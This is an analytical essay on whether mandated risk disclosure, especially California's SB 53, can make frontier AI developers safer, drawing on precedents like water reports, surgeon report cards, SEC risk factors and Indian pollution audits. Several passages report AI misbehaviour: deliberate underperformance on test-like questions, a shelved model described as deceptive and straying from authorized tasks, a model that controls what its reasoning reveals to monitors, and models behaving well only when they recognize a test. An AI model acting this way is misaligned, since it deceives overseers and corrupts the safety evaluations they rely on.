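Disclosure has worked surprisingly well for drinking water. Since the late 1990s, US water utilities have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards, and larger utilities must mail it to every customer. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003, comparing utilities before and after the rule, and those that had to mail reports with those that didn't.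 They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

Massachusetts residents couldn't respond to a bad report by switching water companies, so lost sales can't explain this result. Utility managers more likely feared angry calls, local newspapers and town officials. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) criticizes the reports for confusing measures that don't allow comparisons. But a resident who reads that her utility broke a federal limit on bacteria can tell that something is wrong without comparing it with the next town's, because the government has already decided what counts as bad water. SB 53 has no equivalent limit, so a Californian who reads a developer's risk summary gets much less help in deciding whether to be angry.

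Report cards for heart surgeons show that publishing a clear but slightly inaccurate measure can change conduct for the worse. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite, 2003) used Medicare records to compare heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. It concluded that surgery had shifted toward healthier patients and that the report cards had left patients worse off overall, especially the sickest.

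An invented example shows why. A surgeon operates on 100 patients a year. Ninety are ordinary patients with a 2 percent chance of dying, and ten are very sick, with a 20 percent chance of dying with surgery and a 40 percent chance without it. On average, 3.8 of her patients die each year. If she turns away the ten sickest, her published death rate falls from 3.8 to 2 percent, but two more people die each year. The states adjusted their figures for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment doesn't account for.

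Phillip Leslie thought that if health insurers were graded, they might change their behavior to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't ideal (Stanford GSB, 2005). A frontier developer under pressure to report a low score on a biology test could likewise train its model to do badly on questions that look like the test, without making it less useful to someone who phrases the questions differently.

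### What the better cases have in common

Government inspectors did the measuring in Los Angeles and San Francisco, and Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003. Massachusetts utilities had to report against federal limits. In each case, someone outside the organization had decided what to measure and what counted as a bad result, and the organization could improve at a reasonable cost. The surgeons also faced an outside measure, so having one isn't enough. Unlike a restaurant, which can't limit an inspection to its cleanest dishes, a surgeon has some choice over which heart patients to operate on.

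Attempts to disclose medical errors failed at an earlier stage. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and recommended publicly reporting the serious ones. Several states tried, but Fung and colleagues judged their efforts ineffective. Telling an error from an unlucky outcome often takes an expert investigation, and few people witness a mistake. Patients also choose hospitals on the advice of their doctors and families.

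Weil, Fung and colleagues tested their account against eight major US disclosure laws. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (2006) argues that the most important condition is that both those who disclose the information and those who use it build it into their everyday decisions. *Transparency Policies* lists six conditions under which disclosure works best. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to frontier AI by assessing SB 53, and is not part of their research.

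| Condition in *Transparency Policies* | Does catastrophic AI risk meet it? |
|---|---|
| A gap in information contributes to the problem, and disclosure can close it | Partly; developers know more than outsiders, but often not enough |
| People agree on how to measure improvement | No |
| The information is simple enough to communicate | For specialists, yes; for most customers, no |
| Users have the will and ability to act on it | It depends heavily on the user |
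| The company can feasibly reduce the risk | Usually; it can add safeguards, delay a release or restrict access |
| It is acceptable for some people to be safer than others | No |

The last condition is the hardest for SB 53 to meet. Fung and colleagues illustrate it with leaded gasoline. Congress could have required gas stations to label lead content and let drivers choose, but some communities would then have breathed more lead than others. Because lead can cause serious neurological damage in children, legislators found that unacceptable and banned leaded gasoline. Disclosure works through choices, so it leaves some risk with people who choose badly or have no choice. That is tolerable when the harm is minor, such as an upset stomach. But if four AI developers respond to public pressure and a fifth doesn't, the fifth can still release a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and the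 victims may be customers of the other four.

### Who could press a frontier developer

Customers are the most obvious source of reputational pressure, but probably a weak one. A diner who ignores a restaurant's C hygiene grade may get sick, but a company that buys access to a risky model bears almost none of the harm if a stranger uses the same model to attack a power grid. Large customers have reason to care about some safety faults, because a model that deceives its developer or ignores limits on its task is also unreliable for their own work. Disclosure should therefore create more customer pressure over these faults than over help with weapons, which an ordinary buyer will never encounter.

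Concern for their reputations might push developers further than customers do. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain and having many repeat customers both gave restaurants a reason to stay clean. But franchised restaurants tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation, and posted grades improved hygiene beyond what reputation had achieved. AI developers have a similar incentive to free-ride. A disaster caused by one would damage public trust in all of them, so each gains from the others' caution and has a reason to skimp on its own.

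Investors responded to the toxic-release figures, probably because the releases could lead to cleanup costs and lawsuits. They would respond to a safety report for the same reason if they could learn from it about liabilities the company would actually have to pay. They can learn little about those from a description of how a company "approaches" catastrophic risk. Investors also have little reason to worry about damage so large that the company would go bankrupt long before paying for it.

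In principle, insurers are better readers of disclosures than either, because they employ people to study such documents and can charge careless clients more. But they need a record of losses or a measure they can compare across clients, and neither exists for catastrophic AI risk. Some have responded to uncertainty about AI by trying to limit their coverage. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Those policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, but insurers that can't price the risk of chatbot errors are unlikely to be able to price the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic.

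A developer's own staff may have the most power over it, since the people who can build frontier models are scarce and can leave for a competitor. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticize the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Within days OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms, and it began releasing former employees from them. Although staff don't need a public document to learn what happens inside their company, a published framework can still help them, because an employee who objects to a rushed test can point to a promise the company made in public and the state can enforce.

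Litigation has also prompted developers to act. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced that it would introduce parental controls. The evidence came from the conversations on their son's phone, not from a safety report. SB 53 gives private plaintiffs no right to sue a company for violating its safety framework, but they could quote the framework in a suit under other laws to show that the company had recognized a danger and promised to deal with it. This may be one of the more powerful uses of these documents, and it fits the finding in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* that legal mechanisms work better than economic ones. The possibility of being quoted in court also gives companies another reason to promise little in their frameworks.

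Unlike customers, legislators can make every developer comply, including the laggards. Fung and colleagues observe that companies sometimes improve their disclosures to head off stricter regulation. The threat of regulation gives a developer a reason to avoid a bad report only if the developer expects Congress or the California legislature to act on one.

### When publicity seems to have moved a developer

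Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, which summarizes a model's tests and limitations. The company had promised governments that it would report publicly on the safety of its major models. When TechCrunch asked about the missing card in early April, Google's Tulsee Doshi said that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model became generally available. Google published a card on April 16, about two months before general availability. The timing suggests the criticism led Google to publish it sooner.

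The pressure sped up the publication of Google's model card. Outside experts called the first version thin, and a later one added more about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its international commitments. None of this shows that Google changed how it tested the model, and the company said it had done its safety tests before the release.

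Other cases from 2025 suggest the same. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized it by name. xAI published a model card the following month. But when critics objected that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a model card, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need a separate one, and it never published one. Publicity worked when the company had plainly skipped an accepted practice, but not when the company could argue that the practice didn't apply to its model.

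California's mandate didn't cause any of these, because SB 53's main duties began in January 2026, but the cases suggest what it might add. The statute, rather than the developer, now determines which models count as frontier models, and a large developer that deploys a new one without a transparency report now breaks the law as well as drawing criticism. That should make reports more punctual, but whether it makes models safer depends on whether anyone reacts to the reports' contents.

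OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a change in conduct. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company dropped a release planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

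OpenAI made this decision before the public knew it was needed, so a public outcry can't have caused it, but the anticipation of one could have. If OpenAI had released the model, SB 53 would have required it to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI also had to follow its own published framework or face a penalty. A company in that position might well delay a release rather than publish an embarrassing report.

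But a simpler explanation is that a deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell and dangerous to use internally. Jain attributed the decision to the company's own standards. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, but a company might adopt such requirements because of the law, its customers, its staff or its own fears. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra after shelving it, and the public learned of this encouraging safety decision from a newspaper.

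Researchers will find it hard to separate these explanations. Bennear and Olmstead had hundreds of water systems to compare, some required to mail a report and others not. SB 53's revenue threshold creates a similar division, but only a handful of companies are above it, and they differ from smaller developers in many other ways. The most informative evidence would probably resemble the toxic-release studies. It would show a developer publishing an unflattering result, losing customers, staff or investors over it, and then changing its safeguards more than competitors that had no such result to disclose.

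## Do mandated risk disclosures turn into boilerplate?

A safety report can put pressure on a developer only if it contains something that isn't equally true of the developer's competitors. Critics of SB 53 expect such content to be rare, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. The closest precedent is the risk section that US-listed companies have had to include in their annual reports since 2005. Like SB 53, that requirement sets the subject and leaves the wording to the company. Accounting researchers have studied these sections in detail and found that they have grown longer and more repetitive, but that investors still learn from them. AI developers' frameworks are newer and have a somewhat different problem. They change often, and many of the changes make them less precise.

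### How to measure boilerplate

Compare two invented sentences of fourteen words each:

- Our models may be misused, and we take appropriate steps to reduce that risk.
- In March 2026, 12 biologists from Redwood Labs spent 200 hours testing Atlas 3.

A specificity score is the number of names, dates and figures in a text divided by its word count. The first sentence has none of these, while the second has five: a date, an organization, a product and two quantities.

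Researchers also measure how much of a document consists of phrases that most other companies use, and how much the company has carried over from its previous report. They can check whether readers react, for example by seeing if share prices move when the document comes out.

All of these measures can mislead. A company can fill a report with irrelevant dates. It may also repeat last year's warning because the danger hasn't changed, as with a factory built on an earthquake fault. Similarity between reports is especially hard to interpret, because a disclosure standard would increase it. If every AI developer had to complete the line "Hours of expert testing," their reports would share more words, but the numbers would make them more informative. Readers' reactions are the most direct test of whether a document contains new information, though share prices may move because of something else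 in the same filing.

### Twenty years of risk factors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, tried to forbid boilerplate when it first required most listed companies to discuss their most significant "risk factors." It told them not to "present risks that could apply to any issuer."

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) examined the rule's early years by counting words associated with different kinds of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk, and comparing the counts with the risks each company faced. Riskier companies wrote more and gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. Investors also seemed to use the information, since a company's shares tended to be more volatile after it disclosed more risk than its circumstances would predict.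 The paper concluded that the disclosures were specific to each company and that the SEC had been right to require them.

A company can write at length about its risks without being specific. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured specificity using software that recognizes names, places, dates, percentages and sums of money. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk sections, and analysts were better at judging those companies' underlying risk.

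Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, a study of annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Boilerplate, repetition and text carried over from the previous year increased, while specificity fell. Of the 150 topics that a statistical model identified in the text, risk factors, fair-value accounting and internal controls accounted for virtually all the growth. New requirements from the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards explained most of the increase.

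These findings are compatible. A risk section might contain five informative paragraphs and 40 generic ones, and investors could react to the five while the average quality of the text declined. The timing also matters, because Campbell and colleagues studied the years when the sections were new. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that investors' reactions to these disclosures weakened after the 2008 financial crisis.

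Even professional investors can miss the informative parts of a disclosure. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared each company's reports with its own earlier ones. Most companies repeated their earlier text, and those that made substantial changes tended to have poor share returns in the following months. Changes to the risk section were especially informative about later returns. Prices barely moved when the reports came out, so investors apparently overlooked warnings that anyone could have found by comparing two public documents. If people with money at stake don't make that comparison, a state official with many other duties may not either.

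Listed companies also have a reason to be specific that SB 53 doesn't give AI developers. Under a 1995 federal law, a company gets some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong if it published "meaningful cautionary statements" alongside them, and courts have refused to accept boilerplate as meaningful. Nelson and Pritchard (2016) found in *Carrot or Stick?* that before the 2005 mandate, companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably. The mandate led the other companies to catch up. AI developers, by contrast, expose themselves to a penalty when they make specific promises in their frameworks, so frameworks may drift toward vagueness more strongly than risk factors have.

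### What the SEC did about it

SEC staff must by law review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they write to companies whose disclosures seem inadequate. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) found that these letters also influence companies that don't receive them. Those companies revised their risk factors more, and made them more specific, when the SEC had questioned the risk factors of an industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the same industry. SB 53 doesn't require any agency to review frameworks in this way.

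The SEC can also treat a generic warning as misleading. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors by warning that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that someone already had. The same warning would have been harmless boilerplate at most companies. California's Attorney General could try a similar argument under SB 53's ban on misleading statements if a developer described a danger as hypothetical after its own tests had found it.

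In 2020 the SEC began requiring companies to summarize any risk section longer than 15 pages in no more than two pages. Companies must also group their risks under headings and put any generic ones at the end, under "General Risk Factors." They must now disclose "material" risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, instead of the "most significant" ones.

After telling companies for 15 years not to publish generic risks, the SEC settled for telling them where to put those risks. The placement rule helps readers skip boilerplate, but it doesn't specify how to measure a risk or how much detail to give.

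### A law that accepted almost any answer

The UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 has even fewer rules about what a disclosure must contain. Section 54 requires companies that do business in the UK and have an annual turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on slavery in their operations and supply chains. The statement must describe the steps the company has taken to address slavery, but a company can comply by saying it has taken none. The act suggests six topics, including risk assessment and staff training, without requiring companies to address any of them.

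In 2019 an independent review commissioned by the government estimated that about 40 percent of the companies covered were not complying at all. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees UK corporate reporting, and Lancaster University published a study of 100 large companies. About one in ten had no statement. Only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read, and just over a quarter of the companies reported any indicators of whether their measures worked.

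The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a statement, but by 2024 it had never done so. In 2020 it agreed to make the suggested topics compulsory, but in 2024 a House of Lords committee was still urging it to act.

SB 53 is considerably stronger. It has compulsory topics and financial penalties, and it covers only a handful of closely watched companies, so near-total neglect like that in Britain is unlikely. But companies can address a required topic without saying anything informative, and the UK's experience suggests that a legislature can take a long time to fix even a weakness it acknowledges.

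### How much AI developers disclose

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured AI companies' openness since 2023 with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. For example, a company can earn a point by disclosing how much computing power it used for training, or by describing its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

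*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on transparency. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year, OpenAI's 14, Google's six and Anthropic's five.

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators. The companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI scored for the first time. A change in method had raised the 2024 average by letting companies earn points for sending the researchers information they had never published. In 2025 some companies didn't send a report, so the researchers had to compile the information themselves. But Wan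 and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, so some of the decline was real.

The index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all five were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. If so, reputational pressure may be enough to make a developer publish something, but too weak to make it publish much.

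The index measures omission more than boilerplate, but its findings on testing bear directly on what SB 53 requires. Most companies disclosed results from tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often said little about their methods, and outsiders often couldn't repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. With such overlap, a model may do well on a test simply because it has already seen the answers.

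The 2025 edition came out just before SB 53's main duties took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the law's effects. It comes from people with a stake in the subject, including Rishi Bommasani of the California working group.

### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider."

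Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices, so low scores were to be expected. It is more telling that a framework combining AI companies' best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

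Companies did worst at defining how much risk they would accept. Every company scored below 25 percent, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Companies were also vague about who had the final say. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

The scores have limits. SaferAI checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but didn't assess the quality of the commitment or what companies did in practice. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. They scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

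For a more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas. For their safety frameworks, the companies received these grades:

| Company | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C− |
| xAI | D |
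| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | D− |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and Europe. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. As with the annual reports, the added length did not necessarily make them more precise.

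The two assessments agree on the top two companies, but they aren't independent. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, grades frameworks under the same four headings as SaferAI. The two assessments also use different scales, so comparing their grades can't show whether frameworks improved after SB 53 took effect.

### Frameworks that don't stand still

Unlike annual reports, AI frameworks don't tend to repeat themselves. From Zhu's counts, about 57 percent of existing commitments changed materially between versions in the revisions he traced. That overstates the usual pace, since he left out most of Anthropic's smaller revisions. In one he did check, he found only five material changes in a document with 61 commitments.

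A framework that changes this much can still become more generic with each revision, even if it isn't boilerplate in the sense of text copied forward every year. xAI's framework used to set a measurable limit for deploying a system, a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, which tests whether models lie. The limit was lenient, but outsiders could run the test and see whether a model met it. In June 2026, xAI replaced it with a passage any developer could have written, about applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk with "a margin of security."

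Other commitments became weaker but stayed specific. Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. In April 2026 it changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations" and openly listed the change, so even readers who disagree can tell what Meta decided.

The law may even have given Microsoft a reason to do less. The company had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning its schedule with "regulatory obligations." SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both require a review at least once a year.

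### What three developers publish about biological weapons

The differences are easier to see in a single commitment. The table below compares the lower of OpenAI's published thresholds for biological weapons, and the lower of Anthropic's, with the only one Google DeepMind had in September 2025. The Google wording comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which collected the companies' thresholds. The last two columns show whether a reader can check the statement, meaning that some observable fact could prove it wrong, and whether it is generic, meaning that it would still be true with a competitor's name swapped in.

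| Document | What triggers action | What the company then does | What a reader can check | What any developer could have written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | The model gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Does not deploy the model if the remaining risk is too high, unless further measures reduce it enough | Whether OpenAI announces that a model has reached this tier | That the remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
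| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July 2026 | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keeps its existing protections or better ones, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Whether the filters exist, and partly how well they resist attack | That "specifics may change" |
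| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Requires an internal body to accept a written safety case before external deployment | Whether Google announces that a model has reached this level | That the harm must be "severe" |

Anthropic makes the most specific promise. It involves Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI systems that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material. Anthropic has published test results for an early version, giving others a baseline for later versions. Outsiders can also try to get past the filters. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk is less specific, since any company that wasn't deliberately reckless could make it.

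OpenAI is more specific about the trigger. Its baseline is the tools available in 2021, so the threshold doesn't rise as search engines and older AI models improve. It also describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. But the framework doesn't give the test score that would count as meaningful help. OpenAI sets such scores in advance, then makes "a holistic judgment" that also considers other evidence.

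Suppose 2 of 25 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with a search engine, and 5 of 25 complete it with an AI model. One company could call the difference meaningful, and another could call it too small to be significant. Neither would have broken its framework, because none of the three triggers sets a numerical threshold for the difference.

Vague thresholds leave companies room for judgment. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached its threshold but treated the model as though it had. Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Readers can't tell from the three frameworks whether the models differed or Google required more evidence. Still, the decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies don't always interpret vague thresholds laxly.

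Anthropic acknowledged the problem in April 2026, when it wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even its lower threshold. Its higher threshold, for novel weapons, then covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors. Anthropic wrote that "many models already" did so if those words were taken at face value, but it considered that reading too literal and said it would probably revise the text. It revised the text the following month "to better track the threat model of concern."

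The new version is more informative in some respects. The test is now whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars, and the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But the episode also shows that a threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide the wording didn't mean what it appeared to.

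Google has also revised its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, describes two main changes. Google now tracks some risks before they reach a critical level and has adopted a stricter security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The standard is more specific than a promise of "appropriate" security, but outsiders can't see whether Google meets it.

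### The document the state can enforce

The most specific promise in the table comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company calls voluntary. To comply with SB 53, Anthropic publishes a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which has its own risk tiers and doesn't include that promise. California can penalize the company for violating the framework, but not necessarily for departing from the voluntary policy.

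OpenAI also has both a voluntary framework and a compliance framework, and the voluntary one is stricter in places. Under the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs safeguards while it is still in development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The compliance framework describes an almost identical capability as Tier 3 but has no separate rule for it, only the general promise about acceptable risk that applies to every tier. OpenAI says the compliance framework meets baseline legal requirements, while the voluntary one may go further.

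One would expect this arrangement if companies feared being penalized for precise promises, but a company might also reasonably want to keep a changing technical policy separate from a legal document. In either case, the most informative account of a developer's plans may be outside the document that SB 53 requires.

The division also makes it harder to compare companies. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's did. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. OpenAI's result triggered additional safeguards under its policy, while Anthropic's stronger result triggered nothing under its voluntary policy, though the company restricted access to the model anyway. Anthropic's compliance framework does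 cover cyberattacks, so someone who read only the voluntary policy would wrongly think the company had no framework for them.

### How much vagueness is unavoidable

Developers can reasonably answer that nobody knows how to write a precise threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic gives this reason for not specifying in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

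Anterola and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to turn the companies' thresholds into common minimums that outsiders could audit. For cyberattacks, they proposed requiring stronger safeguards for any model that completes the simulated network attack even once within a set computing budget. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend any numerical threshold. Existing tests focus on whether a model can supply information, such as a laboratory protocol. There are no agreed tests for the later steps, which depend more on equipment and hands-on skill and could matter most in a real attack.

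Even without an agreed threshold, a developer can publish how many novices it tested and how many succeeded with and without the model.

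## How reliable are developers' assessments of their own models?

A published count of how many novices succeeded with a model's help is useful only if the test was fair and the result was interpreted correctly, and SB 53 leaves both the testing and the interpretation to the developer.

A developer's assessment of its own model can be wrong for three reasons. The developer may publish a result it knows or suspects is false. It may choose tests, a level of effort and a danger threshold that are defensible but happen to favor it. Or it may do careful, honest work and still get the wrong answer, because the science is weak or because the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

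Other industries supply good evidence on shading and favorable choices. The evidence for AI is limited to a few cases from 2025 and 2026 in which an outsider checked a developer's work.

### How honest tests can disagree

If a hypothetical model could break into a certain kind of company network in one attempt out of ten, a developer that reported no successes would be lying.

Even an honest developer has to choose how to count successes. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of breaching each network on any one attempt. A developer that gives it one attempt per network should expect a success rate of 10 percent. A developer that gives it ten attempts and counts a network as breached if any of them works should expect 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If the danger threshold is 50 percent, the model is far below it by the first method and well above it by the second. The choice of method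 also affects real results. Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack more often than GPT-5.5, but the two models get the same result if one success is enough and different results if a majority of attempts must succeed.

Developers also decide how much computing power the model may use, which tools it gets, and how long specialists spend on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. The results can be biased even if nobody intends it. A team that gets an alarming score a week before launch will probably look for a mistake in the test, while a team that gets a reassuring score has less reason to. As a result, teams correct mistakes that make the model look dangerous more often than mistakes that make it look safe. The earlier payoff example showed why a developer might deliberately choose light tests, but ordinary deadline pressure can have a similar effect.

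More effort may not fix an honest failure, because sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. This matters because developers read that reasoning to monitor their models. Nobody knew this about the model when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability came later.

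Models that recognize tests cause a worse problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. A developer runs 10,000 tests, the model recognizes them all, and the developer finds no failures. If tests resembled real use, that result would justify 95 percent confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.03 percent. The true rate is more than 16 times higher, and another 10,000 tests would make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate.

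| Source of error | What the developer believes about its report | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate shading | It is false, or probably false | Repeating the same test; internal records; a whistleblower |
| Favorable choices | It is fair | A different reasonable test, or more effort on the same one |
| Honest failure | It is correct | A new kind of test, or an incident |

### The auditors of Gujarat

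The best evidence on shading comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrialized state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

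Even so, plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that reported what they paid for an audit gave an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480. A proper audit of a textile plant, the main kind in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

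1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

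Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate matter (fine particles and droplets in the exhaust), but in the repeat readings, 59 percent of plants exceeded it. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 percent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant in compliance. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

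The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors still reported some false readings under the new rules, since they put 39 percent of the particulate readings in the band just below the limit, where 14 percent of the repeat readings fell.

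Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70 percent of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

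A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the average reduction, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began. They tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the people repeating the readings might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

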